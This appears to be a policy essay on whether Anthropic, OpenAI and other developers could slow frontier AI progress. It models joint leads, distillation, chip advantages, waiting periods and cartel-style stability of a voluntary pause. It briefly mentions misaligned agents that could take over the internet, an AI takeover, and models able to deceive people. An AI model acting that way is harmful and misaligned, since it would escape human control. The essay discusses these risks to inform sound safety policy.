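There is also some evidence about Anthropic and OpenAI models that the public can't use. In October 2026, AI models at both companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that any method for solving 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, according to The New York Times' *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model discovered the core algorithm on 16 October, without human input.

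OpenAI published its result with a machine-checked proof, which takes time to prepare, so its model had presumably found the idea some time before the 26th. The two discoveries were probably weeks apart at most. Researchers had built on the conjecture for decades, so discoveries this close together would be a striking coincidence unless the two models were similarly strong.

This is still only one problem, and two models that both solve it may differ greatly in their ability to solve harder ones. Both companies may have tried it that month because earlier results had made it look approachable. A fair comparison would count the problems that only one company's model could solve, including failures that neither company has any reason to publish.

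The second case is weaker evidence than it looks. The companies announced in early December, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the two found the same weaknesses or which found them first. Because the companies coordinated the announcement, its timing doesn't show that their models found the weaknesses at the same time.

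The statement does establish that both have unreleased models capable of this kind of work. Together with the October result and the public scores, it makes it unlikely that either is more than a few months behind the other, so a slowdown by only one of them would restrain AI development very little.

### Whether followers would keep their speed

A lag measured while everyone is racing may not predict how quickly other developers would advance if the leaders stopped, because some of their speed comes from copying the leaders.

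Dependence on copying slows a follower somewhat while it is behind, and much more once it is ahead. Suppose C trails A and B by 20 points and gains 10 a month, 7 from its own work and 3 from copying, and that the gain from copying shrinks in proportion to the gap. If A and B stop at 100, C catches up in about 2.4 months, instead of the 2 it would take at a constant 10 points a month, and then continues at 7 points a month. If only 2 of the 10 points come from C's own work, it catches up in about four months and then continues at 2 points a month.

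Nobody outside the companies knows how much of followers' progress comes from copying, but the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, suggests that copying matters. OpenAI released the first ones on 12 September 2024, and since then the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. DeepSeek-R1, itself a reasoning model, matched the first of OpenAI's after 130 days, and the average lag of open-weight models only rose from three months to four. If followers had kept to their own slower pace, they would have fallen further behind each month.

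OpenAI had not published its method, so the most useful thing DeepSeek learned may have been that such a method existed. Alternatively, better chips and ideas already in circulation could have sped up both leaders and followers, in which case the followers would have kept advancing without OpenAI.

#### Distillation

The most disputed form of copying is distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A trailing developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than discovering how to get good answers independently.

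Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones through "distillation attacks" on American models and evasion of export controls on chips. It estimates that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by ending both. The lead is now perhaps six months, so if Anthropic is right, the followers owe much of their position to the leaders. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and is arguing for a policy, so its estimate needs independent support.

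Others share this view. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a Chinese campaign to extract American capabilities and links it to a large and growing shortage of computing power. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that illicitly train on the outputs of American models, according to *US-Chinese AI model*, UDLAP's summary of reporting from July. Neither source estimates how many months distillation saves.

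The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain Kimi K3's poor results on cyberattacks. If American services refuse most requests for help with cyberattacks, a developer copying their answers would find few to train on. But Moonshot may just as well have neglected the skill or lacked the computing power to train it. Copying also can't explain why Kimi K3 beat every American model at front-end coding, where it had no stronger model to learn from.

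How much a halt would reduce distillation depends on whether the leaders stop training models, releasing them, or both. Followers can keep copying until they catch up if the leaders stop training but still sell their best models. If the leaders instead keep training but release nothing new, followers run out of outputs to learn from sooner, although the leaders' unreleased models keep improving. Companies that want to slow everybody down would have to stop both training and releasing new models, and withholding releases costs them revenue.

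#### Published research and staff

Published research is harder to cut off, because followers already have it and would keep it during a pause. Fist testified to a US House committee that DeepSeek's core approach drew directly on breakthroughs by American researchers.

New results also spread quickly. After the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. In contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld their methods in the case of the cryptographic weaknesses, so followers know only that there is something to find. Chinese researchers write 23.2% of the world's AI publications by the AI Index's count, so a good deal of research would continue whatever American companies did.

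Researchers have know-how that they never publish. Until now, their movement between China and the United States has favoured the leaders. Wang writes that higher pay and more computing power draw many Chinese researchers to American companies. The AI Index found that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, which leaves more researchers for others to hire. A halt by the leaders could reverse the flow and speed up the followers, because researchers who want to work at the frontier would have a reason to leave any company that had stopped advancing it.

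#### Computing power

Chips are the one thing Chinese followers plainly lack. Fist quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Moonshot recently stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing power, according to UDLAP. Citing the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Feith writes that Huawei will probably produce only 1–2% as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States does.

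A halt by the leaders would not directly give these companies more chips, but it wouldn't take any away, so a follower whose pace depends on its own chips would keep that pace. It might need more chips once it caught up. A follower knows which methods have worked and can skip the experiments that failed, but a leader has to run those experiments. Having a seventh of the computing power would then matter more than it did while the company was catching up.

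Computing power alone doesn't determine how developers rank. Amazon and three other American companies together plan to spend $650 billion in a year, according to Brookings, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to spend about $53 billion over three years. Yet on Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo was almost six months behind the frontier, while Moonshot, which could not serve its own customers, was about two months behind.

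Followers in the United States would probably slow down the least if Anthropic and OpenAI stopped. Google and Meta can buy chips that Moonshot can't, and they could hire researchers from the paused companies without asking them to move abroad. Both were within two months of the leaders on Epoch's index in the spring, so they have little left to copy.

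## How much time a coalition can buy

If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped improving their models today, Google and Meta would probably catch up within about two months. This gap is the pair's *joint lead*, the lag between a coalition and the fastest developer outside it. It limits how long the pair can delay the field's progress.

### Deriving the limit

We can measure capability in months of progress at the usual pace. The coalition's joint lead, L, is how many months its best model is ahead of the fastest outsider's. If the coalition stops and the outsider continues at the usual pace, the outsider catches up after L months. From then on, the frontier advances at its usual pace, but L months later than it would have if the coalition had not stopped.

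Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't change that total. A coalition that keeps a fraction s of its speed reaches st after t months. The outsider draws level when t − L = st, which gives

t = L / (1 − s).

If a coalition with a six-month lead slows to half speed, the outsider needs 12 months to catch up, instead of the six it would need if the coalition paused completely. But the coalition has made six months of progress by then, so the field is six months behind schedule in both cases. The same holds for any lead of L months and any fraction s of full speed, because the coalition gives up (1 − s) months of progress per month for L/(1 − s) months, which totals L months. Slowing down does give researchers and negotiators longer than a full pause would before the lead runs out.

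Outsiders may slow down when the leaders stop, because there is less to copy. If they move at r times their old speed, they need L/r months to close a lead of L months. A six-month lead takes a year to close if outsiders slow to half their old speed (r = 0.5), but only five months if they speed up by 20% (r = 1.2). L/r is the whole delay only if the frontier returns to its usual pace once outsiders have caught up.

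### Five invented developers

Suppose five developers, V, W, X, Y and Z, are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7 months behind the frontier, and developers outside the coalition continue at their current speed. Any coalition that includes V has a joint lead equal to the smallest lag among the developers left out.

| Coalition | Fastest outsider | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| V | W | 1 |
| V, W | X | 2 |
| V, W, X | Y | 4 |
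| V, W, X, Y | Z | 7 |
| V, W, Y | X | 2 |
| W, X, Y, Z | V | 0 |

Y adds three months of delay if X has already joined the coalition, and none otherwise. A coalition of the first four developers can gain seven months, but without X it gains only two, even if Z joins. To maximize delay, a coalition should therefore recruit developers in order of lag, starting with the smallest. If two developers have the same lag, neither adds any delay until both have joined.

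### The limit with measured lags

The table gives a range for each real coalition because the actual lags are uncertain. It assumes that outsiders continue at the same speed. The low figures for Chinese developers come from public indexes, where these developers appear close to the frontier. The high figures come from Epoch AI's index and the US government's own tests.

| Coalition | Fastest developers outside | Delay in months |
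|---|---|---|
| Anthropic or OpenAI alone | The other one | 0 to 3.5 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Google, Meta | Up to about 2 |
| The four September endorsers | Meta | Up to about 2 |
| Every American developer | Moonshot | About 2 to 6 |
| Every American developer and Moonshot | DeepSeek, Zhipu | About 2 to 6 |

Google has stayed close to the frontier since the spring. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 23 October that Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 52 days old. Bringing Google into a coalition with Anthropic and OpenAI adds little delay while Meta stays out, because Meta is about as close. Any delay much longer than two months depends on Meta joining.

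Moonshot is in a similar position among Chinese developers. Its signature alone would gain the Americans almost no time, since DeepSeek or Zhipu is not far behind it on any one set of tests. An agreement that included Chinese developers would have to cover several of them at once, and governments are more likely to achieve that by negotiating with each other than by inviting companies one by one.

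These lags measure how long ago the leaders had a follower's present score, but a coalition needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' present score. The two are equal only when progress is steady, and progress has recently sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

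Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scored 162 on Epoch's index, a level the leaders had passed about six months earlier. But *The Epoch Brief* reported on 11 November that Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026). Moonshot would need about ten months to gain those 12 points at the average pace since 2024, or about five at twice that pace. Only a coalition that included Anthropic would have a ten-month lead, since no other developer had a model at 174.

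### Copying, chips and theft

Nobody has measured r. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that r is below 1 for China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. *America First* makes a similar argument, which it calls speculation, about open models from the rest of the world. A two-month lead would last a year only if outsiders lost five-sixths of their speed.

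*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that months of research are the wrong measure of a lead. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, an advantage that would take years to erase. Bogaart and colleagues give a somewhat smaller ratio, with 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 going to the United States and about 10% to China. A leading American developer has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Extra chips speed up research less than proportionally, so Parrack estimates that the American developer would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good models.

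If that is right, a coalition can gain a delay longer than L by giving up its lead. Suppose American developers lead by six months and stop. Chinese developers keep their speed while there is something to copy, draw level after six months, and then continue at 1/1.9 of the old American pace. If the Americans then match that pace instead of returning to their own, a milestone that was 12 months away at the old pace arrives after about 29 months (6 + 12 × 1.9). The delay is about 17 months, nearly three times the lead.

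That plan requires American governments and companies to keep holding back while China catches up. Amodei, who insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, would probably reject it. Parrack's own suggestion is more cautious. The United States would use part of its lead to work on safety and security. It would then put perhaps twice as much into AI research as China does, so that its lead grows again, and use the rest of its chips for other things. Parrack adds that the American advantage would be smaller if China could pool its chips in a single project and American companies couldn't.

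Theft could end any of these plans early. If someone steals the leader's weights, L drops to zero immediately, and Parrack thinks American developers are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign state. A coalition would have to spend some of the time it buys on security, or it might lose the rest.

### What Anthropic has adopted and what it proposes

Two of the measures Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 affect its speed. It delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day *waiting period* after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable.

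Amodei would like a law to make all frontier companies wait longer, 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to extend the wait. Häggström (2026) complains in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has a model of how quickly AI research accelerates as AI does more of it. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used it to estimate how far these measures would push back two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the project's latest model but took superintelligence as the end point. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen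 and Dean, 2026), a separate proposal, estimated the effect of a 15% cap on the share of a company's computing power used to make models more capable.

| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
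| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap from January 2027 | "Intelligence explosion" | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. The figures for the 14-day wait assume it applies throughout the period of rapid acceleration. Those for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

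### Why the estimates differ

Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks delays overall progress by only two or three days, because pretraining is just one part of it. Researchers continue to improve algorithms and data while the run waits, and the run uses these better methods when it starts. Lifland suspects that the model slightly understates the resulting delay.

A waiting period causes more delay because it slows research itself. Gould and Bostock point out that research still continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Suppose, as an invented example, that help from AI doubles the speed of research every six months. Researchers using a two-month-old model then work at about 79% of full speed. If the doubling time falls to two months, they work at 50%. The same wait therefore slows research more as progress accelerates, which is why each rule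 in the table delays later milestones by longer.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap on computing power with a waiting period before deployment. They would use the cap for an immediate slowdown and the waiting period for its longer-run effects.

Häggström estimates that the 14-day wait would add 84 days of delay, which is more than either modelled figure. This estimate, which Häggström meant to be generous, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate Anthropic from a system it can't stop, and that nothing happens during each wait (6 × 14 = 84). The model gives only 37 days, even though that figure covers the whole path to superintelligence, because in the model research continues during the waits.

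The rule's effect also depends on what developers may do while they wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a version in which the waiting period starts when a developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor, and the developer may keep training that model in the meantime. Blocking further training too would presumably slow a company more, but annawang rejects that option, partly because developers would respond by submitting fewer versions for testing.

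All of the modelled figures depend on how fast AI would advance without any rule. Using a model derived from the AI Futures Project's, *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changed only the assumption about how quickly AI gets better at judging whether a good test result reflects real value. In the model, AI can automate nearly all white-collar work in June 2027 if this skill improves as fast as the others, and in February 2029 if it improves at a sixth of that rate. This 20-month difference is larger than any delay in the table.

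#### One developer or all of them

Each estimate assumes that the developers that would otherwise get there first follow the rule. Lifland's figure of four weeks, for example, holds only if no competitor skips the wait and arrives sooner. If only some developers follow a rule and outsiders keep their speed, the field is held back by the modelled delay or by the participants' joint lead over outsiders, whichever is shorter.

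The pretraining delay sets Anthropic back so little that it could delay alone against almost any competitor. The 14-day wait is less certain to work alone because it depends on how far behind OpenAI is. If OpenAI is more than a month behind, Anthropic can delay the white-collar milestone by the full four weeks, but if the two are level, the wait delays only Anthropic.

The longer delay of 3.5 to 5 months requires every developer less than that far behind the leader to join, which certainly includes OpenAI, Google and Meta. An American law would cover all three but not Moonshot. The law would produce a delay of two months if Moonshot is two months behind, and the full delay the model predicts if Moonshot is six months behind. The one-year delay that Larsen and Dean expect from their cap is longer than any measured lead over Chinese developers, so it depends on a low r or on the American advantage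 in chips.

*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes an amendment that would require a developer to release a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Patel's aim is to help developers iterate on alignment. But a follower could distil each new model while its owner waits to build on it, so the amendment might shorten the lead that allows the owner to wait. Patel wants the rule to apply to the entire industry, but this would avoid the problem only if Chinese developers were included.

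### How much time is enough

Amodei wants to gain an extra year or two, which he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock doubt that his proposals would gain that much time, and the table supports them, since even a 90-day wait delays the white-collar milestone by only about five months. Amodei also accepts that democracies can slow down only by about the length of their joint lead over China, which further limits the delay.

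Amodei hopes to make that lead longer. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his answer to worries about China as a claim that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Anthropic hopes to gain 12 to 24 months by ending distillation and the evasion of chip controls, which is about as long as the delay Amodei wants. His plan is consistent if those measures work as well as Anthropic thinks. With a lead of six months, it works only if Chinese developers slow down by at least half.

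The AI Futures Project proposes a much longer delay. It would put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), although the project's median forecast for AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work is July 2027. Lifland argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, because even with AI's help, researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. A six-month lead would give the coalition ten years only if outsiders slowed to a twentieth of their speed. No cut in distillation is likely to slow them that much, so a delay this long requires China to be in the coalition.

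Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up something more durable. On this view, a small coalition is useful mainly if it grows before its lead runs out.

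The disagreement is mostly about how fast safety research can go. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that current models can teach researchers a great deal. That is a good reason to expect a year of research to achieve more now than it would have in 2023, but it doesn't show that one or two years are enough.

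*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) is a rare attempt to quantify the benefit. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capabilities research. Moving some computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Also taking computing power from capabilities research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point, even under the best rule.

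In this model, most of the benefit comes from doing more safety research, and a developer can get that benefit without arriving later. But the starting risks are assumptions. The model also limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so we can't use it to estimate what ten years of delay would achieve. A 51% chance of catastrophe is far above the very small risk that both Amodei and Lifland want.

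### Plan C

The writer Scott Alexander starts from the possibility that governments never agree on a global pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, explains the terms. Plan A is to work for a global pause, and Plan C covers everything else. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is the view that companies worried about AI should stop whatever others do. Alexander supports Plan A but doubts that it will happen, and thinks SURA would ruin Plan C by taking the most careful companies out of the race. (Irving, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), defends a pause that ends if nobody follows.)

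Alexander's second choice, after a global pause, is for the companies most concerned about alignment to agree to pause among themselves (reply quoted in Pace 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). They could pause for as long as their joint lead lasted. If those companies are Anthropic and OpenAI, they would have at most about two months before Google or Meta caught up.

Careful companies could try to lengthen their lead by racing ahead first. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes Plan C, in which these companies build dangerous AI as early as they can, work on making it safe, and release it just before less careful companies overtake them. Buterin finds this hard to distinguish from the openly nationalist argument for winning the race, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys are supposed to speed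 up.

A lead gained by sprinting also has different effects from a delay. Suppose the leaders reach a dangerous level of capability three months early, then wait three months while outsiders continue at the same speed. The outsiders reach that level on the same date as they would have without the sprint. Researchers get three months to study the dangerous model, but society gets no extra time to prepare, and the model exists for three extra months in which it could cause an accident or a thief could copy it. If outsiders learn from the leaders' advances, they get there sooner.

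When the leaders use their time also matters. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that companies use up their lead when they take precautions that slow them down, so leaders that paused now would let riskier companies catch up. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which is a reason to save the lead for later. Amodei warned in September that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, the leaders should use their lead now.

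Saving a lead for later would be risky because American developers overtake one another so often. A company that waits for the right moment to pause may have lost its lead by then. Alexander concedes that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, and even if they agreed, they would have to trust one another not to resume first.

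## Why members of a coalition stay or leave

A company that joins its competitors in a pause can resume whenever it likes, unless a government has made the pause legally binding. A voluntary pause therefore lasts only while every member prefers staying to leaving. An agreement is *self-enforcing* if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Economists developed this test for cartels, whose members can't enforce their agreements in court either.

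### The test from cartel theory

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, imagined an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel. The cartel sets the price that gives its members the highest joint profit, and the other firms sell as much as they like at that price. Members have to produce less to keep the price up, so an outsider always earns more than a member. The economists quote George Stigler, who wrote that other firms give the promoter of a merger "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

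Higher profits outside are not enough to make a member leave, because its departure lowers the price for everyone. Let M(k) be a member's profit when the cartel has k members, and O(k) an outsider's. The cartel is stable if

O(k − 1) ≤ M(k) and M(k + 1) ≤ O(k).

If O(k − 1) ≤ M(k), a member would earn no more by leaving, since it would then be outside a cartel with one member fewer. If M(k + 1) ≤ O(k), an outsider would earn no more by joining. D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that at least one stable cartel always exists among a finite number of identical firms. You can find one by starting with one member and adding firms until the next one wouldn't gain by joining.

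A stable cartel may achieve little, though. In the worked example, the only stable size is three, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred. With ten firms, the example's demand and cost curves imply that a cartel of three raises the price and its members' profits by 2.3%. A cartel of all ten could raise both by 33%, but each firm would then earn more by leaving.

Barrett's (1994) *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* applied the idea to treaties, which no third party can enforce. One of its two models determines the number of signatories, the terms and the response of non-signatories together. The other treats the treaty as a game that countries play repeatedly, and allows only punishments that the parties would not want to renegotiate away. In both models, a treaty does little better than no treaty when many countries share the resource.

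### Six developers

Suppose there are six identical developers. Each developer that practises restraint loses 5 and gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of 2. If a coalition of k developers practises restraint, each member gets 2k − 5 and each outsider gets 2k.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
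| 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 6 | 7 | – | 10 |

A coalition needs at least three members for each to gain from it. With three, each member receives 6 and gives up 5, for a net gain of 1. This coalition is stable. If one member left, the other two would each lose 1 by continuing, so they would stop too, and the developer that left would get 0 instead of 1. A fourth developer would do worse by joining, because it gets 6 outside and would get 3 inside. With three members, the six developers gain 21 in total, half of the 42 they would gain if all six joined.

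The example doesn't determine which three developers join. Each would rather stay out, because outsiders get six times as much as members, so all six may wait for another to join first.

The last column assumes that after a member leaves, the others continue their restraint if at least three remain, and otherwise stop because restraint would leave them worse off. In the full group of six, a member that looked further ahead might expect its departure to lead others to leave until only three remained. It would then get 6 outside the coalition, less than the 7 it gets now, so it would stay. All six could therefore stay if everyone believed that one departure would lead to more.

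Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, calls it a depressing result that cooperation is often hardest when it would achieve most. In the example, if each developer's restraint were worth only 1 to each of the six, members would gain only if all six joined. All six would join, and each would gain 1. If each developer's restraint were worth 3 to each of them, two members would be enough for both to gain, nobody else would join, and the six developers together would get a third of the possible total gain.

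### Four front-runners

In the six-developer example, each new member helps as much as the one before. That isn't true of slowing the frontier when several developers are almost level. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gain little unless Meta joins too.

As an extreme case, suppose there are four front-runners. Each loses 5 by restraining itself and gains 8 only if all four do the same. If they do, each nets 3. If one leaves, the benefit disappears for all four, the others stop restraining themselves too, and everyone gets 0. Because each developer is pivotal, none can benefit from the others' restraint without joining.

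The outcome in which no developer restrains itself is just as stable as the one in which all four do. A developer that restrains itself alone loses 5 and gains nothing, so nobody wants to go first, and one refusal ends the agreement for all four. If a developer has to commit before it knows what the others will do, it gains on average only if the chance that all three others will join is above 62.5%. If they decide independently, each of them has to be about 85% likely to join. With six front-runners and the same payoffs, each of the other five would have to be 91% likely to join. A promise that takes effect only when everyone has signed would remove most of that risk.

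### Which game developers are in

A coalition needs to know whether it is in the six-developer game, where outsiders free-ride, or the four-developer game, where restraint fails unless all four join. In the six-developer game, free-riders need a reason to join. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) found that without sanctions on outsiders, the only stable climate coalitions cut emissions very little. In the four-developer game, developers only need to believe that the others will join.

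Why members stay or leave depends partly on the coalition's aim. Each developer that adopts precautions against accidents helps a little, so others are tempted to free-ride. In a slowdown, any developer that trails the leader by less than the delay the coalition wants can wreck the agreement, while developers further back can free-ride.

Whether a member leaves also depends on what the others would do afterward. If they would keep restraining themselves, it loses little by leaving. Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait require nothing of its competitors, who can already free-ride on both. Anthropic refuses to adopt the longer wait unilaterally, which is how a developer would behave in the all-or-nothing game.

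Company leaders describe a pause as something they would join only if every competitor did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such statements are weak evidence of what a company would do, because one that planned to free-ride would make them too.

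How dangerous developers believe AI to be is more informative, if anyone can find out. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full development speed. Once capability is ahead of safety, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The stable outcomes depend on the effective rate of disaster from racing:

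- below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and a permanent safe pace is not
- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are stable
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and universal racing is not.

In one example, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, the game is all-or-nothing, with one good outcome and one bad one. Firms that think the danger is small will race whatever others promise and however much they trust each other. The firms in this model care only about profit, so concern for other people would widen the range in which pacing is possible.

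The best evidence would be how rivals respond when one developer slows down, but models disagree about what they would do. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, rivals in the model of Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, slow down too if the commitment is credible. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that the response depends on Π, the prize for winning the race, and B, what each of N labs would be worth without it. Rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if Π/B is more than N(N − 2), and by speeding up if it is less. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times B for rivals to slow down, and with five it must be more than 15 times B. Anthropic's current delay is a poor test because six weeks is too short for a change in a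 competitor's plans to stand out.

### More rivals and more knowledge

The payoffs in both games are invented. Researchers who model AI races try to derive payoffs from what a developer gains by finishing first. The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Here e stands for enmity, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

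Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions. The table gives the chance of disaster that the model's formulas imply for μ = 2 and e = 1.

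| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between teams lowers the risk from 60% to 20%, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging teams. However, extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

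In the model, knowing about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions in order to stay ahead. This is limited evidence against inspecting competitors, since teams in the model choose their precautions once, can't respond to what they learn, and have no agreement to check. An inspector who reported only whether a member had kept its promise, and not how good its AI systems were, would avoid most of the problem.

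The model has other limits as a guide to coalitions. No team in it can pause, and only the winner can cause a disaster, so it leaves out accidents by developers in second or third place. Its percentages depend entirely on the values chosen for μ and e. The direction of its effects is more reliable, and competition also makes matters worse in recent models. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more firms enter. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect the result to be worse for them than having no advanced AI. A catastrophe caused by a rival would hit them anyway, so they may as well try to win.

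Gan puts numbers on the temptation to leave a slowdown. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month makes a catastrophe sufficiently less likely. The required reduction in cumulative hazard (roughly the probability of catastrophe, when that is small) is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

for a lab that is racing, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. If one rule binds all the labs, the requirement is only r, because nobody's odds change when everyone arrives a month later. With three labs and Gan's values, a racing lab wants a reduction of 0.083 for each month, and the common rule demands 0.0025. Three racing labs get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.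 Under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance is 6%.

At the slow pace, each lab would gain by speeding up again, and Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge would not hold. That conclusion partly follows from the model's assumptions. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities research, then chose the parameter κ to make that the equilibrium, which built in a strong temptation to race. The labs in the model also choose one speed and keep it, so they cannot threaten to resume racing if another lab cheats. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, that threat sustains the agreement.

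In Gan's model, if every lab immediately published all its capabilities findings, labs would slow down without any agreement because none could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

Leaders with a small lead are probably the hardest members to keep. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) derives the point at which a leading country prefers a moratorium to racing on, given that its rival accepts one. With the value of winning set at 1, the leader pauses if the cost of a catastrophe, C, satisfies

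C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − e^−B) / (1 − q) − 1.

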